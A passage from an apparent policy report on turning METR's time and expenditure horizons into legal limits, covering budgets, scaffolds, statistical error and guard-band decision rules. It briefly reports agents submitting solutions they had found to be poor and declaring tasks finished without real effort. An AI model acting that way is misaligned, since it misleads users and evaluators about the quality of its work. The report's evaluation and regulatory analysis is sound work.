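Dollars also cover costs that a token count misses, such as the computing an agent uses to run experiments. METR (2026) proposed a measure based on total spending in July. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. If the agent improves a result by *A*(*x*) percent after spending *x* dollars, and people need *c* dollars for each 1%, the expenditure horizon is the value of *x* at which

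$$A(x) = \frac{x}{c}$$

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave an estimate of roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

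Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, when training took 85.56 seconds. Each run was limited to $10,000 and five days, and each agent had 32 GPUs for its experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR retested the claimed improvements. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real improvement, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speed-up, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

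METR estimates that people have put about $250,000 of work into the contest and concludes that agents working alone have so far had little effect on progress there. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so the result may already understate what agents can do.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

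| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR thinks it probably underestimated the human cost, partly because contestants drew on published research that other people had paid for. A regulator could learn more from the agents' spending curves. Dividing each horizon by the human cost in its row gives the agent's speed-up at that level of spending. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.16% after $160, 0.92% after $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400, so the last $7,100 added almost nothing. A regulator would have learned little from a bigger budget, at least on this task.

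Dividing the expenditure horizon by the wage converts it to hours, so Opus 4.8's $3,300 becomes 22 hours of human work. METR calls this conversion awkward when much of the money goes to experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Its agents probably ran more experiments than they needed, but METR doubts that spending less on them would have changed the horizons much.

The expenditure horizon would be undefined when a legislature most needed it, because the return curves for an agent and for people would never cross if the agent's returns never fell behind. METR notes that if this happened across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated. A law based on the expenditure horizon would have to treat a missing horizon as over the limit.

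### The clock

METR's runs also have a time limit, and a tight one would favour fast servers. Anthropic's faster version of Opus 4.6 could get a longer horizon than the ordinary version if agents reached the time limit before using up their token budget. Waiting for experiments also uses up time. In earlier NanoGPT runs, METR gave each agent a single machine. When it let agents run experiments on several machines at once, they spent money on tokens about twice as fast because they waited less between experiments.

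The official time limit should be long enough that tokens or money almost always run out first, and the report on each system should give the number of runs that reached the limit. Hacking tests may need a shorter limit, because if defenders would notice an intrusion within a day, a test that gives the agent a week measures a threat they don't face.

### Attempts and helper agents

METR averages six separate runs per task. On its longest network attack, AISI ran the strongest models ten times at up to 100 million tokens, but several others only five times. A legal test should use the same number of attempts for every system and has to specify whether the budget covers one attempt or all of them.

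With AISI's example figures, and assuming that every run uses its whole budget, attempts with a budget of 2 million tokens use 40 million tokens per success, while attempts with a budget of 50 million use about 167 million. Many short attempts would therefore use fewer tokens if they were independent, but repeated runs at the same task tend to have the same outcome, and models solved some of AISI's tasks only in long runs.

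Irregular proposes choosing a budget by its cost per success. This cost is high for very short runs, which rarely succeed, and falls as the budget grows. It rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a customer. A regulator asking whether an attacker could break into a system at all should use a larger budget, because even an expensive break-in shows that the attack is possible.

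A single agent may also contain several agents. Before each action, METR's Triframe scaffold has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code can start helper agents to search through code or plan the next steps. The official budget should include every helper's tokens, or a developer could run ten agents and count the tokens of only one.

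### The scaffold

METR found no statistically significant difference in time horizon between its usual scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex. It mostly uses Triframe and ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and many people expected these products to produce much longer horizons. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. To see whether the differences could be chance, it recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

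One reason may be that people usually work alongside the commercial products, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes made a plan, discovered at the last step that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR's researcher thought better prompting might help moderately. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also do better, but the researcher doubted its horizon would more than double. Doubling would still move a model from seven hours to fourteen.

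The software that runs the tests can also change the measured time horizon. When METR moved from its own system, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the original tasks in both. METR reported that o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6, and that both models scored significantly better under Vivaria. The differences nearly disappeared on the revised tasks.

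METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 with Triframe, so requiring one scaffold for every model would unfairly shorten some models' measured horizons. An official laboratory could test each model with two standard scaffolds and the developer's own, then use the longest horizon. Taking the longest of three noisy results would overstate the horizon slightly, but using only the developer's scaffold would let a company submit a bad one to get a shorter horizon.

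### Tools and effort

The regulator must also list what the agent can use, including internet access, file editors and GPUs. In its 50-million-token tests, AISI added a tool that condenses a run's history so that the model can keep track of more of it. Without such a tool, a larger budget may help little. Internet access has to depend on the task, since an agent that can look up the answer doesn't have to work it out.

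To draw out a model's full ability, METR's evaluators have to choose a scaffold, fix failures that have nothing to do with ability and, for openly available models, find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data. In the scaffold comparison, for example, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. In the NanoGPT tests, METR prompted agents to keep going because they often declared themselves finished without having tried very hard. METR says the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks.

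Two laboratories could report different horizons for the same model if they put different amounts of effort into testing it. A rule could require the laboratory to follow a minimum set of steps and publish the hours it spent, and require the developer to hand over its best prompts. For hacking tests, a laboratory short of staff should probably spend money on more tokens before working on clever prompts, since an attacker could buy the same gains.

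### Three rules for the budget

A statute could give every task a fixed budget, allow as much as a skilled person would charge for the task, or require testing at any budget a developer can afford. The table compares these options for tasks of different lengths.

The fixed column uses AISI's budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost less than $60 each, so 2.5 million tokens would cost less than $3 at the same rate. The human-cost column uses METR's rate of $150 an hour. The last column uses $23,000 a day, the list price of what an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile was using in October 2026.

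| Human time of the task | Fixed budget | Human-cost budget | Affordable budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $3 | $2.50 | $23,000 |
| 1 hour | $3 | $150 | $23,000 |
| 12 hours | $3 | $1,800 | $23,000 |

A fixed token budget makes tests cheap to run, easy to repeat and good for tracking trends. But a 12-hour task gets the same number of tokens as a one-minute task, so systems may fail the long tasks because they run out of tokens, and the official horizon would then partly measure the budget.

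A budget equal to the cost of hiring a person for the task grows with the task and has a natural limit, because an ordinary customer who had to pay more would hire the person. It would also settle how much an agent may spend, which METR says time horizons don't fully specify. METR adds that this omission matters little if an agent's performance stops improving at spending well below the human cost, and much more if it is still improving at that level. The test would be expensive but feasible. Six full-budget runs of each of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January 2026 suite would cost at least $223,000 per system.

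The weakness of a human-cost budget is that some users would pay more than the human wage for an agent. A criminal may prefer an expensive agent to an accomplice who could talk. Companies short of researchers may also value agents above their price. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In a separate question about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team.

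Setting the budget at what the model's owner can afford comes closest to the worst case, but a tester couldn't say when the test was finished. AISI found no plateau in performance on its network attacks even at 100 million tokens. The same model would also get different horizons depending on who owned it, since a rich company can afford more. Six runs at each of those 31 long tasks would cost about $4.3 million, at $23,000 a run.

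For software tasks, the human-cost budget is the best of these, because extra tokens seem to stop helping fairly early. For hacking tasks, the law could allow a multiple of the human cost, such as ten times, and let the laboratory stop sooner if doubling the budget no longer lengthened the horizon. Choosing the multiple would be a political judgement about how much a determined attacker would pay. The laboratory could still publish a fixed-budget result so that models could be compared over the years.

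### A better scaffold after release

A model could pass its official test in March and cross the limit in June, when someone outside the company publishes a scaffold that doubles its time horizon. If the law ignored the new scaffold, the official figure would understate the model's horizon for as long as people used it. But if the law punished the developer for sales made before June, no company could rely on passing the test.

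A workable rule would leave the March decision valid for the past and require a new test once there is good evidence of a longer horizon. Any new safeguards would apply from the date of the new test result. The regulator could also retest widely used models every six months with the best public scaffold. METR's comparisons suggest that many of these retests would change little. A scaffold that let a model use a much larger budget would be a bigger concern. AISI could not tell how much of the gains it measured came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

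Developers can also change the model without renaming it. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that finished both of AISI's simulated attacks was newer than the one AISI first tested. A pass should therefore cover only the exact version tested.

If a retest goes badly, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor customers, cap their tokens or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Downloadable models therefore need a tougher test before release, with several scaffolds, a larger budget and a margin for later improvement. If the limit were 12 hours and the regulator expected later scaffolds to double the horizon, such a model's measured horizon would have to be below six hours.

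A company that sells a scaffold able to push an approved model over the limit should have to report the scaffold and pay for the new test. That won't work for a hobbyist who posts code for free, so the regulator needs its own money to test scaffolds like that.

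## How large the measurement error is and where it comes from

A time horizon is still uncertain when the tasks, scoring and test conditions are fixed. METR used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main example when it looked for errors in its own method. It put the model's 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, at 11 hours 59 minutes, and Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval stretches from about two-thirds of a day's work to more than a week and a half of work.

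### What the interval covers

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap, which resamples the collected data many times to estimate how much the result depends on which data were collected. The suite has 79 task families. In each round, a program draws 79 families at random and puts each one back after drawing it, so some families come up more than once and others never. Any one family has a 37% chance of missing a given round, since (1 − 1/79)⁷⁹ ≈ 0.37. The program then draws tasks in the same way from each chosen family, and attempts from each chosen task. It recalculates the weights, fits a new success curve and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

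The interval therefore shows how far the horizon might have moved if METR had built its suite from other tasks of the same kind. The first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, wrote in a note for METR that about one random draw of tasks in forty would be hard enough for METR's code to give a horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes. He added that he had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

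For most models, the interval runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. The first four rows below are METR's figures from January 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 2.2 |
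| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h | 5.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided because the suite has so few long tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the tasks that matter most are those at lengths where the model succeeds about half the time. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. When a bootstrap round happens to draw mostly solved tasks, it includes few failures, so the fitted curve falls slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite. The many shorter tasks constrain the lower end of the interval. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which he recalled as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

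The overlap between the intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is weak evidence that the models are equally capable. Both attempted the same tasks, so a sample of tasks that is unusually hard for one tends to be hard for the other, and the errors partly cancel when the two are compared. Kwa says error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" for this reason, though he still sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A rule based on whether a system outperformed a named older one would therefore be somewhat easier to apply accurately than a limit in hours.

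### Why more attempts barely help

A company that disputed its result might ask the regulator to run the same tasks again, many more times. This would help very little, because most of the error comes from which tasks are in the suite. A simple case shows how much. Suppose *N* tasks near an agent's horizon divide as GPT-5's did: the agent always passes a third, always fails a third, and passes the rest half the time. If each task gets *n* attempts, the standard error of the agent's average success rate, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

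$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{12n}\right)}$$

Extra attempts (a larger *n*) shrink only the second term, which reflects luck on the mixed tasks. The one-sixth reflects differences between tasks.

| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 9.1 percentage points |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 7.8 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 7.5 |
| 60 | 6 | 360 | 5.5 |
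| 120 | 6 | 720 | 3.9 |

Going from six attempts to a hundred costs almost 17 times as much and removes 0.3 points of error, while doubling the number of tasks removes 2.3 points. Extra attempts may help even less in practice because, as Zhao points out, runs launched together can share infrastructure, so a fault in the test computers could spoil all of them at once.

Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. METR would need about four times as many tasks, or roughly 900, to narrow an interval from a factor of two each way to a factor of 1.4, and about 12,000 to get within 10% each way. Both figures assume that the new tasks are as varied as the current ones. For the strongest models, the length of the new tasks matters more than their number. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the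 upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### The slope, and a mistake that affected it

The bootstrap assumes that METR's curve has the right shape and that the human times are correct. The statistician Alexander Barry examines both assumptions in METR's March 2026 note.

The shape matters most for strong models. Nearly all the data on Opus 4.6 come from tasks shorter than its horizon, so the horizon depends on how steeply the curve is falling where the data thin out. Suppose the data firmly established that the model's odds of success on four-hour tasks were two to one. METR's formula would then give a 50% horizon in hours of

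$$h = 4 \times 2^{1/\beta}$$

Lowering the slope β from 0.63 to 0.54 raises the horizon from 12 hours to 14.4 hours, though the two curves would look nearly identical on a chart.

Something close to this happened in early 2026. METR's fitting procedure contained a regularisation term, a penalty that statisticians add to keep a fitted curve from taking extreme values. It chose the curve that maximised

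$$C \times (\text{fit to the passes and failures}) - \beta^2$$

with *C* set to 10. The second part rewards a small β, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. For weak models this usually shortened the 50% horizon, and for strong ones it lengthened it. It also lowered the 80% horizons of models generally. METR corrected the mistake by setting *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty with no practical effect.

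According to the update log on METR's time-horizon page, Opus 4.6 was added on 20 February, and the correction on 3 March lowered its estimate from about 14.5 hours to about 12. If the law had banned systems with horizons above 13 hours, Opus 4.6 would have been illegal for eleven days and then legal, with no change to the model, the tasks or the test runs. A statute that specifies the version of the task suite should therefore also specify the version of the analysis code, and how past decisions are treated when someone finds an error in that code.

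Failures on very short tasks can also flatten the curve. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but models occasionally do. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model manages 90%, the fitting procedure penalizes the gap heavily and flattens the whole curve to reduce it. Barry tested the effect by altering the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

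The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, but they give a shorter 50% horizon. A developer could in principle get a strong model under a legal limit by training it to stop making silly mistakes on easy tasks. Kwa describes a similar effect, in which a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a shorter 80% horizon because the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

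### Other curves

Barry then fitted the same data with about ten alternatives. Some had thicker tails, so that a failure on an easy task affected the fit less. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, assuming that any system sometimes fails at trivial tasks. Another forced all models to share one slope, and several assumed almost nothing about shape and averaged success over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

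He compared the curves by removing one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the results on the missing family. The curve with a shared slope did best on both of his measures, and it puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours. METR's own curve did about as well as most of the others, so there is no strong reason to abandon it, but also no reason to treat its 12-hour estimate as the default.

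Changing the fitted curve usually affects the ranking of models much less than their estimated time horizons. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's curve to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. That is enough for ranking models, but a legal limit depends on the number of hours, and two horizons of the same order of magnitude can fall on opposite sides of it.

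These choices affect the 80% horizon more than the 50% one. The statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), using a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. For one leading model, probably Opus 4.5, he got an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes averaged over all tasks, compared with METR's 42 minutes. Barry replied that a similar model he had built gave 80% horizons for recent systems that were about twice METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks whose human completion times were experts' guesses. Moss's model treated errors in those guesses as real variation in difficulty, while Barry's handled the guessed and timed tasks separately.

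Two statisticians took the same general approach with different versions of METR's suite, and one got a much lower figure than METR's while the other got a higher one. Moss thought estimates of 80% horizons depend mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions. This weakens the case for a limit based on the 80% horizon, even though such a limit would take longer to outgrow the task suite.

### Noise in the human times

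Estimated human completion times are a growing problem. Kwa and colleagues had to estimate the time for 21 of their 169 tasks, or 12%. In the January 2026 suite, that share had more than doubled, and most of the longest tasks had only estimated times.

Barry measured how noisy the human times are by comparing the times of people who completed the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with the times people later achieved. About 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. For a task estimated at eight hours, that second range runs from two hours to 32. By Barry's figures, averaging three successful baselines narrows the 80% range to a factor of about 1.8.

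Random errors in the task-length estimates bias the result. The tasks at the top of the list are there partly because someone overestimated them, so a model that solves a "20-hour" task may really have solved a 10-hour one. The errors also scatter easy tasks among the long ones and hard tasks among the short ones, which flattens the success curve. Both effects lengthen the 50% horizon of a model near the edge of the suite. The flattening also shortens the 80% horizon.

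Nobody can remove the noise, but it is easy to add more and watch what happens. Barry did this with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He created 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the curve to each copy, and worked out how the horizon grew as the noise increased. Then he ran the trend backwards to the point where there would be no noise at all. For Opus 4.6, the trend implies that one extra dose of noise, equal to what the data already contain, lengthens the horizon by about 57% on average. Taking away the existing dose would then give

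$$\frac{11 \text{ h } 59 \text{ min}}{1.57} \approx 7 \text{ h } 38 \text{ min}$$

which is a cut of 36%. The average hides a great deal of variation, though. Among the copies with one extra dose, the effect ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%, so the correction could be anything from zero to 60%. Barry's summary for leading models is a cut of around 30%, with very high uncertainty. As a cruder check, he lowered every task listed above eight hours to exactly eight. This reduced recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%, which suggests that a few wildly overestimated tasks aren't responsible for the long horizons.

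The next table shows how the noise correction changes the estimate for Opus 4.6 under four curves. The uncorrected figures for the last three curves are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50%, corrected for noise | 80% horizon | 80%, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 10 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 17 min | 1 h 25 min |
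| One slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 36 min | 1 h 30 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 8 min | 1 h 14 min |

The 50% horizons from the four curves span almost four hours before the correction and about one hour after it, so much of the apparent disagreement between curves may have come from the same noisy times. A regulator therefore shouldn't add the separate reductions for curve shape and noise, because they overlap. An eight-hour limit would have applied to Opus 4.6 on all four uncorrected curves and on none of the corrected ones.

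Leaving out the public tasks as well brings the corrected figures down to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, still near the bottom of the original interval. That exclusion alone lowers this model's horizon by 40%. Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally give results inside the published intervals and that task selection is still the largest source of error. But nearly every change he tried lowered the 50% horizon of recent models. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite is therefore probably somewhat under 12 hours, although the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

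Bootstrapping and adding noise can't detect errors that all point the same way. Tom Cunningham, one of Kwa's colleagues, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if experts consistently misjudge how long such work takes, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The results also depend on the averaging method. Using an ordinary average of people's times instead of METR's geometric mean would make those times about 25% longer, which could move a system's time horizon from 12 hours to about 15. Neither method is wrong, but a law has to specify one.

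### Nguyen and Fithian's re-estimation

All of this assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026 on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They gave each system an ability score and each task a difficulty score, as exam boards do to compare pupils who sat different papers. Then they estimated how difficulty depends on human time using a flexible curve, whereas METR's formula assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

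Their fuller version allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, lets tasks in one family resemble each other, and treats repeated runs as partly redundant. To test the curves, they split the task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the fifth, rotating until each group had served as the test. They scored the predictions in twelve ways. Barry's shared-slope curve had already beaten METR's on eleven of them, and both new versions beat Barry's on all twelve.

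Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. Difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a straight-line fit misestimates these systems' horizons. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the re-estimation gives no reason to change the figure for Opus 4.6.

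If a government required a new safety review each time a developer's best system doubled its time horizon, the reviews would be evenly spaced on METR's chart but would mark very unequal gains in ability. The developer would face four reviews between 2 and 32 minutes, for systems that differ little in ability, and four more between 32 minutes and about eight and a half hours, for a far larger gain.

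A flat stretch also magnifies measurement error. If *a* is a system's ability and *f* is the function that converts the logarithm of human time into difficulty, a small error in ability produces an error in the horizon, counted in doublings, of about

$$\Delta \log_2 h \approx \frac{\Delta a}{f'(\log_2 h)}$$

The denominator is the steepness of the curve at that point. Where difficulty rises only a quarter as fast as elsewhere, an error that would normally be a factor of two becomes a factor of 16. Today's leading systems are well past the known flat stretch, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the curve to stay straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's data ended. If there were another flat stretch between 40 and 160 hours, a limit set there would be nearly impossible to enforce fairly, however many tasks the suite had.

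They also found that their ability scores, when rescaled to fit METR's chart, were almost identical to METR's published figures, with a fit of 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Oddly, the scores matched METR's horizons more closely than their own re-estimated horizons did. METR's straight-line method therefore seems to produce a good measure of general ability at these tasks, which it then expresses in hours. The ability score would be the sounder basis for a law that moves in equal steps, but like the Epoch Capabilities Index, it has no units that voters would recognise.

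## Deciding cases close to the line

Suppose a law bans AI systems with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours, and the official laboratory gets the same result for Claude Opus 4.6 as METR did, 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The developer can point out that the estimate is only half the limit. The regulator can reply that the true horizon might be nearly three times the limit. A statute that gives only a number of hours doesn't settle who wins.

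Metrology, the science of measurement, handles cases close to the line with decision rules, which specify in advance how measurement error affects a verdict. The standard reference, *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), distinguishes the legal limit, which applies to the true value that nobody can observe, from the acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. The interval between the two is the guard band.

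OIML's guide covers only quantities that have essentially one true value, so a statute would have to specify the population of tasks and the test conditions before the guide could apply to a time horizon. The guide also assumes that the laboratory has already corrected any known bias. Noise in the human times probably makes the estimated 50% horizons of leading systems too long, so a guard band set without correcting for it would probably be in the wrong place.

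### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The simplest rule compares the estimate with the limit and ignores the interval. OIML calls this simple acceptance, or shared risk, because a verdict on a value right at the limit has about a 50% chance of being wrong, whether it is a pass or a fail. Inspectors therefore usually also cap the measurement uncertainty. One rule for checking measuring instruments allows an uncertainty of at most a third of the error that the instrument itself may have. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the UK's accreditation body for laboratories, explains why simple acceptance criteria alone can't define a valid decision rule.

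A law can instead require proof that a system is below the limit. The laboratory then clears it only if the whole interval lies under the limit, and any doubt counts against the developer. OIML calls this guarded acceptance.

The opposite choice is guarded rejection, which requires proof that the system is above the limit, so the developer gets the benefit of the doubt. OIML gives the example of speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard error of 2% and the speed limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above.

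Opus 4.6 would fare very differently under the three rules:

| Limit | Compare the estimate | Require proof of being below | Require proof of being above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| 8 hours | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| 24 hours | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| 72 hours | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules disagree only when the limit falls inside the interval, but the interval is so wide that most limits proposed for current systems would fall inside it. The choice of rule also changes the effective limit. If the written limit were 24 hours and the rule required proof that a system is below it, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass, because its horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes and the upper end of its interval is 12 hours 9 minutes. Opus 4.6 would fail, so in practice the ban would start at a measured horizon somewhere between 5 and 12 hours.

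The burden of proof also affects how companies behave. If the developer has to prove its system is below the limit, it has a reason to hand over records and help pay for more tasks, since both narrow the interval. If the regulator has to prove the system is above it, a noisy test helps the developer, which could gain by withholding the model's reasoning or anything else that would make the result clearer.

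For a duty to test and report, the developer should have to prove that its system is below the limit, because a needless report does little harm. For fines and criminal penalties, the state should have to prove that the system was above the limit, as it does for speeding. A ban is a harder case, but a developer asking for permission to release a system is much like a drug company, which has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The developer also has the best access to the evidence. If the legislature accepts that argument and makes the developer prove that its system is below the limit, it should set the written limit higher to allow for the guard band, or the law will ban systems it was not meant to ban.

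### The undecided zone in months

Horizons grow by doubling, so the width of an interval translates into time. If horizons double every *D* months, an interval from a lower end *a* to an upper end *b* covers

$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)$$

months of progress. From 5.3 to 66 hours is 3.6 doublings, which is about 15 months at a four-month doubling time. A test with that much error can show that leading systems will cross a limit at some point, but it can't date the crossing to within a year. For most models, METR's interval is closer to a factor of two each way, or about 8 months.

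The zone also widens as the law demands more certainty. The next table applies a factor-of-two interval to a 24-hour limit.

| Certainty required | Proved below at | Proved above at | Width of undecided zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 hours | 43 hours | 7 months |
| 97.5% | 12 hours | 48 hours | 8 months |
| 99.9% | 8 hours | 72 hours | 13 months |

To be as certain of a violation as OIML's example requires for a speeding ticket, the regulator would have to measure a time horizon three times the legal limit. The police need to measure a speed only 7% over the limit.

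A regulator could calculate a guard band for each system from its own interval, or use one fixed band for all. The World Anti-Doping Agency uses a fixed band. It adds 1.645 times the largest uncertainty it accepts to each drug threshold, and every laboratory applies the result however precise its equipment is, according to *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) from ILAC, the global association of bodies that accredit laboratories. A fixed band for time horizons would remove the advantage of a noisy test. The regulator would also need to set a maximum interval and require laboratories to add tasks before ruling on any system whose interval exceeds it. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 would probably exceed any such maximum.

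OIML points out that wrong verdicts are rare when few items have values near the limit. A legal limit on time horizons, however, would tend to make products bunch just below it, because companies would try to build the strongest system they could still sell.

### The margin in Europe's road tests

European lawmakers have fought over a guard band of this kind. The on-road emission tests that followed the Volkswagen scandal use portable equipment, which is less accurate than a laboratory, so the European Commission multiplied the legal limit by a "conformity factor". This gave manufacturers the benefit of all the measurement uncertainty. The limit for nitrogen oxides rose from 80 mg/km to 168 mg/km for a transitional period and was due to fall to 120 mg/km.

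Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. The General Court of the European Union held that the Commission had no power to amend a limit set in legislation by applying coefficients to it, and that a gap this large made it impossible to know whether a car complied with the standard, according to the court's *Press Release No 198/18* (2018). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 2/22* (2022) reports that the higher court set this judgment aside because the regulation did not directly concern the cities, so they could not challenge it.

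The margin shrank anyway. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to European vehicle rules, shows the nitrogen oxides factor falling from 2.1 to 1.43 and then to 1.10, with reviews as the instruments improved. The European Parliament had wanted to drop the factor by the end of September 2022, but the Council, which represents the member states, thought this was too early without better equipment. The margins also differ by pollutant. ICCT (2022), a table from the International Council on Clean Transportation, gives a factor of 1.34 for particle numbers at the stage where the nitrogen oxides factor is 1.10.

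A guard band of a factor of two on a time horizon would be about as generous as the margin allowed in Europe's first on-road emissions tests. To avoid a lawsuit like the one over that margin, a legislature should put the guard band, or the formula for calculating it, in the statute itself. The formula could narrow the band automatically as the official test suite becomes more accurate, and software and hacking could have separate bands.

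### A procedure with an undecided verdict

Giving no verdict is honest but impractical. The first edition of ILAC's guidance, in 1996, did not allow a laboratory to declare a pass or a fail when the interval crossed the limit. This was inconvenient, so the guidance did not spread as widely as expected, according to 植松's 2020 talk for the Japan Accreditation Board, *ILAC G8 Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity改定について*. The 2019 edition offers four verdicts: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. With a 24-hour limit, Opus 4.6 would get a conditional pass, because its estimate is below the limit but its interval extends above it. With an eight-hour limit, it would get a conditional fail.

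A law still has to specify what happens to the systems in the middle. A workable procedure would be:

1. Before testing, the regulator publishes the limit, the versions of the suite and the analysis code, the guard band and the maximum size of any further test. ILAC expects the parties to agree on the rule before measurement, because the same result can pass with a narrow band and fail with a wide one.
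2. The laboratory measures the horizon on the standard suite. A system whose guard band lies wholly on one side of the limit gets a final ruling.
3. Any other system is undecided. Its developer may release it only under temporary conditions, such as human supervision and monitoring of customers, while the laboratory tests it on new tasks close to the legal length.
4. If that test also fails to settle the matter, a default in the statute applies. The system counts as over the limit for reporting and supervision, and as under it for penalties.

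Food inspectors already work in two steps like this. Nandrolone, a steroid banned as a growth promoter, occurs naturally in some animals, so OIML's example sets a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or above, and a confirmation procedure follows.

### Testing at the legal length

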